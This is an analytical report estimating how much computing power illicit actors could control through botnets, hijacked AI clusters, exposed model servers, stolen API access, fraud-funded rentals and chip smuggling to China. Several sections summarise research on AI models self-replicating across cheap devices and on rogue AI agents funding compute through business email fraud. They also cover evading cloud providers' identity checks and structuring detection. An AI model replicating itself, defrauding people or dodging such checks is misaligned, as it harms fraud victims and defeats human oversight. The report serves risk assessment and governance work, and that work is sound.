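No survey shows what share of infected PCs have a gaming card. Valve, which runs Steam, reported 132 million monthly users for 2021, and Microsoft has reported about 1.4 billion Windows devices in use, which suggests that roughly one PC in ten belongs to a gamer. The table therefore assumes that 10% of infected PCs have a gaming card. That may be too high, because infected computers are probably older than average. The table also assumes that each card performs 50 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's RTX 3060, for years one of the most common cards in Steam's monthly survey.

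TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic*, an Italian news report on research by the AI company Anthropic, equates a pool the size of Kimwolf with about 40 H100s. Divided among two million cheap TV boxes, that is 20 billion FLOP/s each, about four times the speed of a typical PC in the Storm botnet.

| | PCs with gaming cards | Other PCs | TV boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 (assumed) | 900,000 (assumed) | 2,000,000 (Kimwolf) |
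| Peak speed of each (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^13 (mid-range card) | 5 × 10^11 (assumed) | 2 × 10^10 (from press report) |
| Combined peak speed (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^18 | 4.5 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^16 |
| Combined peak in H100e | 5,050 | 455 | 40 |
| Share of time available | 27% (Torpig) | 27% (Torpig) | 27% (assumed) |
| Utilisation | 30% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) |
| Efficiency after network losses | 20% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |
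| Usable speed (FLOP/s) | 8.1 × 10^16 | 7.3 × 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^14 |
| H100s in a data centre doing the same work | 205 | 18 | 1.6 |

The last row assumes that an H100 in a data centre achieves 40% utilisation. On these figures, the million PCs would do the work of about 220 H100s, and the two million TV boxes would do the work of fewer than two. The PC pool has over 130 times the usable computing power with half as many machines. The tenth of PCs with gaming cards supply 92% of that pool's computing power.

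The share of PCs with gaming cards is therefore the most important unknown for a botnet of PCs. If 2% of the million PCs had one, the botnet would do the work of about 60 H100s, and if 30% did, about 630. The number of machines may matter less. A botnet of 300,000 PCs, 30% of them with gaming cards, would have nearly as much computing power as a botnet of a million PCs with gaming cards in 10%.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed 20% efficiency after network losses, which applies to machines working together on one task. If each PC could work alone, for instance by running a small model that fits on its own card, the pool would lose almost nothing to the network and would do the work of about 1,100 H100s.

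Even so, the PC pool would have fewer graphics cards running than Folding@home did. With 27% of machines available, about 27,000 cards would be running at a time, about a tenth of the 280,000 that Zimmerman and colleagues counted among Folding@home's volunteers. Matching that number would take a botnet of about ten million PCs.

An experiment described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) offers a check on the assumptions about TV boxes. An Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of AI bought 15 off-brand TV boxes for about $55 each and split one AI model among them. The model has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion of them for each token. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about one word every three seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat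 that doesn't need data centers*.

At two operations per parameter for each token, the 15 boxes did about 3 billion useful operations per second, or about 1% of their combined peak of 300 billion (20 billion each). The table assumes 6% for the TV boxes (30% utilisation multiplied by 20% network efficiency). At 1%, the whole pool of two million boxes, with 27% available as before, would do the work of about a quarter of one H100. An operator might do better by processing many requests at once, so the experiment does not set a firm limit, but it gives no reason to think that the table underestimates the boxes' computing power.

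BADBOX 2.0 had more than ten million devices. If they were all as fast as these TV boxes, their combined peak would be about 200 H100e, and under the table's assumptions they would do the work of about eight H100s. At an assumed one billion FLOP/s each, Mirai's 600,000 cameras and routers had a lower combined peak than a single H100.

### Has any botnet run AI models?

No botnet of home computers or devices has been confirmed to train or run AI models for its operator. The recent botnets made money in ways that require little computation. For instance, TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 generated fake ad views, and Kimwolf's operators sold traffic attacks and the use of people's internet connections. A $55 TV box is almost as good as a gaming PC for these purposes, so the operators had little reason to seek powerful hardware.

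Botnets already serve the AI industry by renting out their internet addresses. Krebs on Security describes residential proxies as a major source of mass content scraping for AI projects. Scrapers use the rented addresses to copy text and images from websites that would block them if all their requests came from one place. The AI training takes place on other computers.

A story that circulated in June 2026 claimed that a botnet known as 7777 was training AI models. It does not appear to rest on published research and may be a garbled version of *Chinese agents caught rebuilding botnets* (Lyons, 2026), which covered the return of a botnet linked to the Chinese state and, separately, Chinese attempts to influence the American debate about AI data centres. The botnet that returned was JDY, which consists of about 1,500 routers and other small devices and scans the internet for exposed systems,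 according to *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026). If each device were as fast as a TV box, all of JDY would have about 3% of the peak speed of one H100, far too little to train a useful language model.

The nearest thing to a botnet built for AI is an advertisement on a criminal forum, which Morag (2026) analyses in *Mycelium Framework*. The seller offered software that would sort infected machines by their processors, graphics cards and other resources and give each one suitable AI work. Morag, a researcher at the security firm Flare, calls it the first such offer that the firm has seen. The seller provided neither source code nor proof that the software worked, and Flare's searches found no other trace of it. Morag considers most of the individual features technically credible, since earlier malware has had nearly all of them. He also notes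 that criminals have long used botnets to mine cryptocurrency and more recently to crack passwords. Those tasks suit a botnet much better than a large AI model does, because they split easily into small independent pieces.

In the advertised system, the most demanding work would go to machines with stolen access to commercial models such as Claude. The computation would then run in the AI company's data centre, and the infected PC would only pass on the request. Such a botnet could give a criminal much better AI than its own hardware could run, which an estimate in H100e would not capture.

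Zhou and Freeman also examined whether an AI model might assemble a botnet and run copies of itself on it. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. In another test, a much larger model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated Android devices on a closed network in four of five attempts. The researchers had removed the devices' password protection, so Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes the result as a best case for the malware.

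GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device rather than copying itself, as Tom's Hardware points out. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so one copy would fill the memory of over 250 TV boxes with four gigabytes each. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match its ability at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think a model able to spread on its own could follow soon after, and estimate that such a pool would take days to double in size. Anthropic has not yet seen a complete case outside its tests.

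## How much data-centre hardware could be hijacked or rented under false pretences?

A standard AI server holds eight H100s, with a combined peak speed of 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. About 160 PCs with mid-range gaming cards would match that peak, but after the earlier allowances for downtime and network losses, it would take about 3,200 gaming PCs, 320,000 ordinary PCs or eight million TV boxes to do as much useful work as one server. The server's chips have 640 gigabytes of fast memory in total, so GLM-5.2, which would fill the memory of more than 250 TV boxes, would fit in two or three servers.

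AI servers are much scarcer than PCs, however. The 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would fill 2.5 million eight-chip servers, while the world has well over a billion PCs. Owners and renters also watch servers more closely because they are so expensive, and somebody usually notices if one stops doing its work. H100s have mostly rented for between $2 and $4 an hour since 2025, and at $3 per chip an eight-chip server costs about $17,500 a month.

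### What mining malware has earned

Cryptocurrency mining provides the best record of what criminals do with hijacked computing power. Miners' computers compete to solve puzzles, and the winners receive new coins. Most miners join groups called mining pools, which share out the rewards, and many of these pools publish what they pay each account. Researchers who know which accounts belong to criminals can therefore add up what those accounts earned.

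*A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) analysed 1.2 million malicious programs used in mining operations, extracted the account details from them and looked up the payments. The accounts had received about 741,000 Monero, a cryptocurrency that people can mine profitably on ordinary processors. These payments were worth about $58 million at the exchange rates on the days they were made, and amounted to 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation.

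The true total was higher, because the study left out mining that runs inside web pages and one popular mining pool published no payments. The researchers found nearly 5,000 criminal accounts in that pool. Ten of the 2,235 operations received 60% of the coins, including one that received 22%, while nine in ten operations earned fewer than 100 coins each. Scaling up from a typical operation would therefore badly underestimate the largest ones.

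Earning 4.37% of Monero took only modest hardware. In mid-2018 all Monero miners together made around 500 million attempts at the puzzle per second, and an ordinary PC made about 300. If malware did 4.37% of that work, it needed the equivalent of about 73,000 PCs running all the time. At the speed assumed earlier for a PC without a gaming card, those PCs had a combined peak of less than 40 H100e. Monero's puzzle favours ordinary processors with plenty of memory, so criminals could earn well from machines that would be nearly useless for AI.

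### ShadowRay

Criminals have also mined cryptocurrency on hardware useful for AI. Ray is free software that spreads AI work across a cluster of servers. Its developers intend it for closed networks, but many users leave it open to the internet, and criminals have been taking over such clusters since 2023. The security firm Oligo, which discovered the attacks, named them ShadowRay.

Press reports of the first campaign, in March 2024, gave a value of about $1 billion but disagreed about what it measured. According to The Record, it was the value of the machines and computing power that the attackers had compromised. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads* made the much weaker claim that they could have compromised that much in seven months. VentureBeat also reported that a single top-end machine could cost $858,480 a year to rent. At that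 price, $1 billion would rent about 1,160 machines for a year, or 9,300 chips if each machine had eight. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, but neither report gives the number of chips in them.

A second campaign came to light in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0*, by Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo, reports more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. Some were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that criminals had taken over some of the rest but did not say how many.

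One hijacked cluster reportedly had over 1,000 machines and would cost more than $3 million a year to rent. That is roughly $3,000 a year for each machine, or 34 cents an hour, a normal price for a small server without an AI chip. At $3 an hour, $3 million would rent only about 114 H100s for a year. The cluster therefore probably consisted mainly of ordinary processors, and its 1,000 machines may have been less useful for AI than 15 servers with good AI chips.

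Other clusters in the campaign contained A100s, the Nvidia AI chip that preceded the H100. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw several criminal groups fighting over the same machines, so the groups' pools overlap, as botnets do. Oligo sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them, but its evidence shows that criminals can control AI hardware in data centres, probably at a scale of hundreds or thousands of chips rather than tens of thousands.

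### Model servers that anyone can reach

The gap between exposed and hijacked machines is even wider for Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Ollama does not require a password, so anyone who can reach an exposed server can use its models.

For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for such servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 13,254 on an average day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and a quarter on just one. About 770 new addresses appeared each day and a similar number vanished, so the daily total stayed fairly steady. As with botnets, a server whose address changes is counted more than once in the yearly total.

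SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 servers over 293 days, of which about 23,000 formed a persistent core. A group of 5,000 servers was capable and reliable, and available 87% of the time on average.

Neither study measured the servers' chips, but the models the servers run give some indication of how powerful the chips are. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data has only 135 million parameters and would run on almost any computer. In SentinelLABS's data, the largest group of servers, about a quarter, ran models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which usually fit on a gaming card when compressed. If all 13,254 servers had a mid-range gaming card, their combined peak would be about 670 H100e, and that of the 5,000 most reliable would be about 250 H100e.

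Those figures are probably too high, though the studies differ on where the servers are. SentinelLABS places 56% of them on the networks of telecom companies, including home internet providers. Xu and colleagues could classify fewer than half of their addresses, and most of those belonged to cloud and hosting companies. Home servers are more likely to be gaming PCs, while many cheap cloud servers have no graphics card. A few servers with much better chips could raise the total.

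Both studies measured exposure, and neither counted how many servers strangers had used. The 13,254 servers therefore should not be included in an estimate of existing covert pools, but the number is useful as a limit on what an illicit actor could find in this place on a given day.

### Stolen access to AI models

Some criminals use stolen passwords or keys to send requests to a commercial AI model, which gives them the model's output but not control of the hardware. The account holder gets the bill. The security firm Sysdig, which named this "LLMjacking" in 2024, calculated that one victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. That would rent about 640 H100s around the clock at $3 an hour each. The computing power actually used is smaller, because AI companies charge more for their models than the computation costs, and Sysdig's figure was a possible maximum for an account used to its limits.

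Free access is also open to abuse. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to 64 AI services so that other programs can use it. Of these projects, 93% began in 2026. Of the 62 services with published terms, 58 explicitly forbid at least one of the practices involved. The study counts projects rather than requests, so it shows that the practice is spreading but not how much computation it uses. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, also describes a shadow market that sells discounted access to leading models, driven by high prices and regional restrictions.

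None of this access lets an illicit actor train a large model from scratch or run a model of their own choosing. The AI company still runs the model and can refuse requests or close the account. That may not matter much to a criminal who only wants good answers, but an AI system trying to run copies of itself would still need hardware.

### Turning money into computing power

An illicit actor with money can rent servers instead of hijacking them. The provider knows its machines are in use but may not know who is using them or for what.

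METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the best-known argument about this route. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered AI agents that copy themselves and gather resources outside human control. They argued that such agents could, for example, earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to transfer money.

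The sum of $200 million is plausible but depends on how much fraud goes unreported. The FBI recorded $2.77 billion in losses to business email fraud in 2024, and 5% of that is about $140 million. For 5% to reach $200 million, losses would have to be at least $4 billion. Worldwide losses could well be that high, because the FBI's total consists mainly of American cases that victims chose to report.

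To convert such an income into computing power:

H100-hours = revenue × share left after costs ÷ hourly price × share delivered before accounts close

The table applies this to $300 million a year. The first column assumes nothing goes wrong. The second uses assumed values for the obstacles, since nobody has measured them.

| | No obstacles | With obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $300 million | $300 million |
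| Share left after recovered payments, money laundering and other costs | 100% | 50% |
| Price per H100-hour | $3 | $4 |
| H100-hours bought | 100 million | 37.5 million |
| Share delivered before accounts close | 100% | 70% |
| H100-hours used | 100 million | 26 million |
| H100s running all year | 11,400 | 3,000 |

With no obstacles, the money would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP of training at 40% utilisation, above California's threshold. With the assumed obstacles, it would pay for about a quarter of that. Using the FBI's figure instead, with the same obstacles, gives about 1,400 H100s. Even that many would provide far more computing power than any botnet of home devices is known to have held, and more than the exposed Ollama servers are likely to have.

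The table represents identity checks as a higher price, because a customer who cannot pass them has fewer providers to choose from. Strict checks at every provider could reduce the total to almost nothing, but at present some companies rent out eight-chip servers with hardly any checks.

Supply limits large rentals more than small ones. A total of 11,400 H100s would be about one in 4,400 of the world's estimated stock, but most of that stock belongs to companies that use it themselves or have promised it to long-term customers. Someone who wants thousands of connected chips in one place normally has to negotiate a contract, and the provider will look into who is paying. Renting the same number as hundreds of separate servers is easier. Separate servers would suit an actor who wanted to run many copies of a model, but they would work poorly for training a model.

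When a provider closes an account, the actor loses the remaining rental time and whatever the machines were working on. Closures become more likely as a pool grows, because the actor makes more payments and uses more providers who might notice something odd. This is the main reason to doubt that an AI system could keep turning crime into computing power at an ever larger scale. Governments may find it hard to stop the fraud, but they can more easily stop the purchase of computing power, which passes through companies they regulate. However, closing most of the accounts might not end the operation. If the agents worked in many independent groups, each with its own money and servers, investigators who found one group might learn nothing about the rest.

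### Has the threat grown since METR's analysis?

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication but gave the threat lower priority in its own work. AI companies' attention has also shifted. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). An illicit AI population running on a few thousand H100s could still do a great deal of fraud or hacking, but it could hardly overtake the largest AI companies in developing better models, because they have millions of chips.

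Later papers disagree about how soon AI systems could manage it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put the necessary level at tasks that take a person weeks, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would have reached about 37 hours by December 2026, close to a full working week.

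According to the same paper, even people with few resources may soon be able to release AI agents that spread by themselves. Its forecast is less certain for the most capable models, which may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. Small models can therefore spread more easily, but they are less able to earn the money to pay for good servers.

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from AI 2027, forecasts about 100,000 rogue AIs operating by November 2026, most of them earning money to pay for more computing power. No evidence of such a population had emerged by early December 2026. Renting one H100 for each AI at $3 an hour would cost $2.6 billion a year, nearly nine times the income in the table, though the AIs could manage with fewer chips by sharing them. In the scenario, governments respond in 2027 by imposing very strict identity checks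 on cloud customers, but the more capable AIs mostly get around them.

### Could cloud providers notice a job split among them?

An illicit actor who rents enough chips to train a large model could divide the work among several accounts or providers, so that no single job looks large. Banks face a similar problem when criminals break a large payment into small ones, a practice called structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud providers to detect the computing equivalent.

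Seferis and Fist's method starts with the provider sorting individual jobs by comparing three quantities with set limits: the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. The limit on total operations is deliberately low because many smaller jobs may belong to one training run. If the law applies from 10^26 operations, they suggest examining jobs from 10^24.

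The provider then adds up the operations in each customer's possible training jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange a lot of data. A total above the legal threshold leads to an inspection, as does a combined speed high enough to train a leading model within about three years. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, that speed corresponds to about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. A customer who splits such a run into 50 jobs of 2 × 10^24 operations would therefore still face inspection. Adding unrelated activity would not help, since it can only increase the quantities the provider measures.

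Seferis and Fist base this argument on how training works and did not test it on real cloud records. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model, that all of them verify their customers' identities, and that they share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. Providers already collect most of the technical measurements but currently share little of this information. The assumption of fewer than ten providers is reasonable for the very largest models but much weaker for a run of 10^24 or 10^25 operations, which would fit on the hardware of dozens of smaller cloud firms.

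Seferis and Fist say the method fails when the separate parts of a training run hardly need to communicate. Researchers have reduced communication about 500-fold in experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, using four groups of eight H100s. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would still be detectable for a leading model, because it would be large and would recur at regular intervals. The method is also of little use against an actor who only wants to run copies of a finished model. Those copies don't need to exchange data, so the traffic between servers wouldn't link them.

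Identity checks would matter more in that case, but the law requires them less widely than Seferis and Fist suggest when they write that providers must already verify customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers should verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models, but it had not finalised the rule by the end of 2025. American providers may not serve people or companies under US sanctions. Under guidance from May 2025, they may also need a licence if they know that a customer in China or certain other countries will use a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These duties depend on what a provider knows about its customers, and it may know very little. China requires real-name registration for many online services, and its large cloud companies ask for it. The European Union's AI Act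 does not require companies that rent out hardware to verify their customers' identities.

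## How many AI chips have been smuggled, and how do analysts count them?

Someone who smuggles chips has the hardware itself, so they can't lose access the way a renter does when a provider closes the account. The largest known supply of smuggled AI chips is in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and far more than researchers have found in botnets and hijacked servers.

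Most of the smuggled chips probably reached China in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk points out that buyers had less reason to smuggle before October 2023, because Nvidia could still legally sell China slightly weakened versions of its best chips. The incentive grew in April 2025, when the US government began requiring licences for the H20 as well.

### The alleged cases

Epoch AI first collected public allegations, from indictments and journalists' investigations, that chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains to China in 2024 and 2025. It excluded attempts known to have failed. The 12 alleged cases total about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s (H100e), because many of the chips are Nvidia B200s, a Blackwell-generation chip about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

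Two cases account for almost 90% of the total. The larger involves Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its senior vice-presidents, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. They did not charge Supermicro itself. According to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers on the men's instructions, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts the orders at about 5% of what Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

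The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the remaining 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, as allegedly missing. Missing chips are not necessarily in China, so this is much weaker evidence than an indictment.

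The other ten cases come to about 30,000 H100e. They range from a company with 10,000 H100s to a student with six A100s.

### From allegations to a total

Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100e. Dividing 282,000 by the median detection rate of about 25% would give 1.13 million, but the model discounts the allegations first. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro orders went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then makes a general adjustment for false or exaggerated reports, using a median accuracy of 80% with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. The table applies the middle of each range in turn.

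| Step | Counted as detected (H100e) | Total at 25% detection (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Every allegation in full | 282,000 | 1,130,000 |
| Supermicro at $1.9 billion, not $2.5 billion | 247,000 | 990,000 |
| Megaspeed at 25,000 chips, not 50,000 | 191,000 | 770,000 |
| 20% off everything for inaccurate reports | 153,000 | 610,000 |
| Epoch AI's published median | about 130,000 (implied) | 530,000 |

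These rough steps come within about 15% of the published figure. The gap probably comes from discounts on the smaller cases and from the shape of each range, since the full model is a Monte Carlo simulation that draws values from across each range instead of using only the middle ones. The model's median of 530,000 is a little under half of the total from the allegations.

The next table starts from the 610,000 in the rough calculation and changes one assumption at a time.

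| Assumption changed | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| None | 610,000 |
| Detection rate of 10% | 1,530,000 |
| Detection rate of 60% | 255,000 |
| Detection rate of 80% | 190,000 |
| No missing Megaspeed chips reached China | 430,000 |
| All 50,000 reached China | 790,000 |
| Only $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China | 370,000 |
| 61% of reports accurate | 470,000 |
| 94% of reports accurate | 720,000 |

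The estimate depends far more on the detection rate than on anything else. Epoch AI gives two 90% intervals for this rate, 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a note. The note's interval is probably closer to the model that produced the results. If the rate is equally likely to be above or below its median by any given factor, the median is the square root of the product of the two limits. That is 24.5% for the interval in the note, which matches the median given there, and 28% for the interval in the main text. The choice of interval changes the low end of the estimate by about a quarter but does not affect the high end, which depends on the 10% limit that both intervals share.

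The evidence on whether 25% is reasonable is mixed. Epoch AI argues that investigators detect smuggled chips more easily than some other illegal goods, because catching a repeat offender often reveals earlier deals. But some investigations are still secret, and US officials stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the public heard about the case. The agency that enforces the export rules is also small. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double the agency's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

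A 25% detection rate also implies that about 400,000 H100e went undetected. Nearly four more schemes as large as the discounted Supermicro case would account for them, but it would be surprising if all of those had stayed out of the news, so many small deals are a more likely explanation. Given the average speed of smuggled chips in the model, 400,000 H100e is about 280,000 chips, or 1,100 orders of 250 chips each. Reporters have found at least 70 sellers in China. If 70 sellers split the orders evenly, each would have needed to fill only about 16 in two years.

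### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI's other estimate starts with these sellers. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so many dealers advertise and journalists can count them. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month. The calculation is:

chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

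For 2024, the model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers and, following CNAS, 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. If each figure could be too high or too low by the same factor, the middle values are 75 sellers and about 1,600 chips per seller, or roughly 120,000 chips in total. But a few very large sellers would raise the average to about 2,700 chips per seller and the total to 200,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Including those would bring the 2024 total to between 145,000 and 250,000 chips.

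For 2025, the model uses a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers because journalists published fewer counts that year. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, while the H20 was off the market. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold in those months, including nearly $400 million through one company. The median estimate for the two years together is 700,000 H100e.

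The main weakness is the number of chips per seller, since the upper limit is 59 times the lower one. Sellers' own claims don't help much, because several sellers may advertise the same chips, and some may advertise chips they only hope to obtain. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the claimed quantities implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

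### Does averaging make the result look too precise?

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. The average has a narrower interval than either estimate because Epoch AI assumes their errors are independent.

If the errors were perfectly linked, both estimates would be too high or too low together, and each end of the combined interval would be the weighted average of the corresponding ends of the two original intervals. With 60% of the weight on the diversion estimate, the interval would be 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e instead of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 600,000 instead of 660,000. Averaging independent draws raises the median because both estimates have a long tail of high values.

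Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, but they link the errors in the two estimates only slightly because they total about 9,000 H100e. Both estimates also depend on what journalists could see of the same trade and on similar evidence about how many of the chips were Blackwells, which links the errors more strongly. If the assumed Blackwell share is too high, for example, both estimates are too high. The published interval is therefore somewhat narrower than it should be.

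The lower end needs the most caution. Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100 equivalents, but its diversion estimate, taken alone, implies roughly a one in five chance that the total is below that.

### How other estimates compare

CNAS made the first detailed estimate, for 2024 only. It modelled small purchases from resellers separately from large purchases by cloud companies, and arrived at a median of around 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk then ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI set their results beside its own, with 90% intervals in brackets:

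| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

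The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more H100e, because it assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's total is slightly too high on its own assumptions. It counts the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as 140,000 H100e, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were slower A100s. Correcting this would reduce the total to about 415,000 H100e.

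The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based much of its count of sellers on the CNAS model. A single news story can also shift the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

US officials once gave a far lower estimate of about 25,000 restricted chips in China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. People familiar with US investigations also doubted that any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000 chips. The 25,000 estimate now looks much too low. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China from Supermicro would alone contain about 16,000 chips, and most of those allegedly arrived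 within two months.

### Evidence since April 2026

Trade statistics provide the most useful new check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e smuggled through Malaysia alone. Part of the gap may instead reflect ordinary servers, or goods in transit that the two countries record differently. Still, the figure doesn't depend on a detection rate, and it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand H100e.

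A much higher estimate appeared in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause of Jensen Huang's departure* reports that SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chip production, believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. SemiAnalysis did not publish a number of chips. If the figure covers all the power that data centres need for the chips, it corresponds to about 1.5 million H100e at one kilowatt each. Tom's Hardware assumes it covers only the chips' own rated power, which would mean 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. The H200s would equal 2.1 million H100e, since an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, and the B200s would equal 3.8 million.

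Only the lowest of these readings falls within Epoch AI's interval. The SemiAnalysis figure probably includes chips smuggled during 2026, which would explain part of the difference. Undetected smuggling before 2026 could explain all of it only if the detection rate were below 10%. Without knowing how SemiAnalysis reached its figure, we can't easily give it as much weight as a model whose assumptions are public, but it suggests the true total is more likely to be above 660,000 than below.

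C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, looked for documented purchases and found much smaller numbers. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade records also showed 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware (*Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold to China*) reports that one Hong Kong company handled $8.7 million worth in a single day, and that C4ADS gets most of its money from the US government. The purchases and shipments together are worth less than 0.4% of the amount in the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations. They are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions but of little use for estimating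 the total, and C4ADS itself considers them a large undercount.

In October 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged the owner of a California technology company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026). If those servers held the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 17,000 H100e. Taiwanese authorities charged several people in August with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million, as GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports.

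Adding the Californian case to the model at full value would raise the diversion estimate by about 50,000 H100e, after applying the 20% discount and dividing by the 25% detection rate. This would be partly a mistake, because that rate already allows for many cases that investigators had yet to find. The new case may mean that they have now detected a larger share of the same total.

The Supermicro allegations have become stronger. The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, but the senior vice-president has pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

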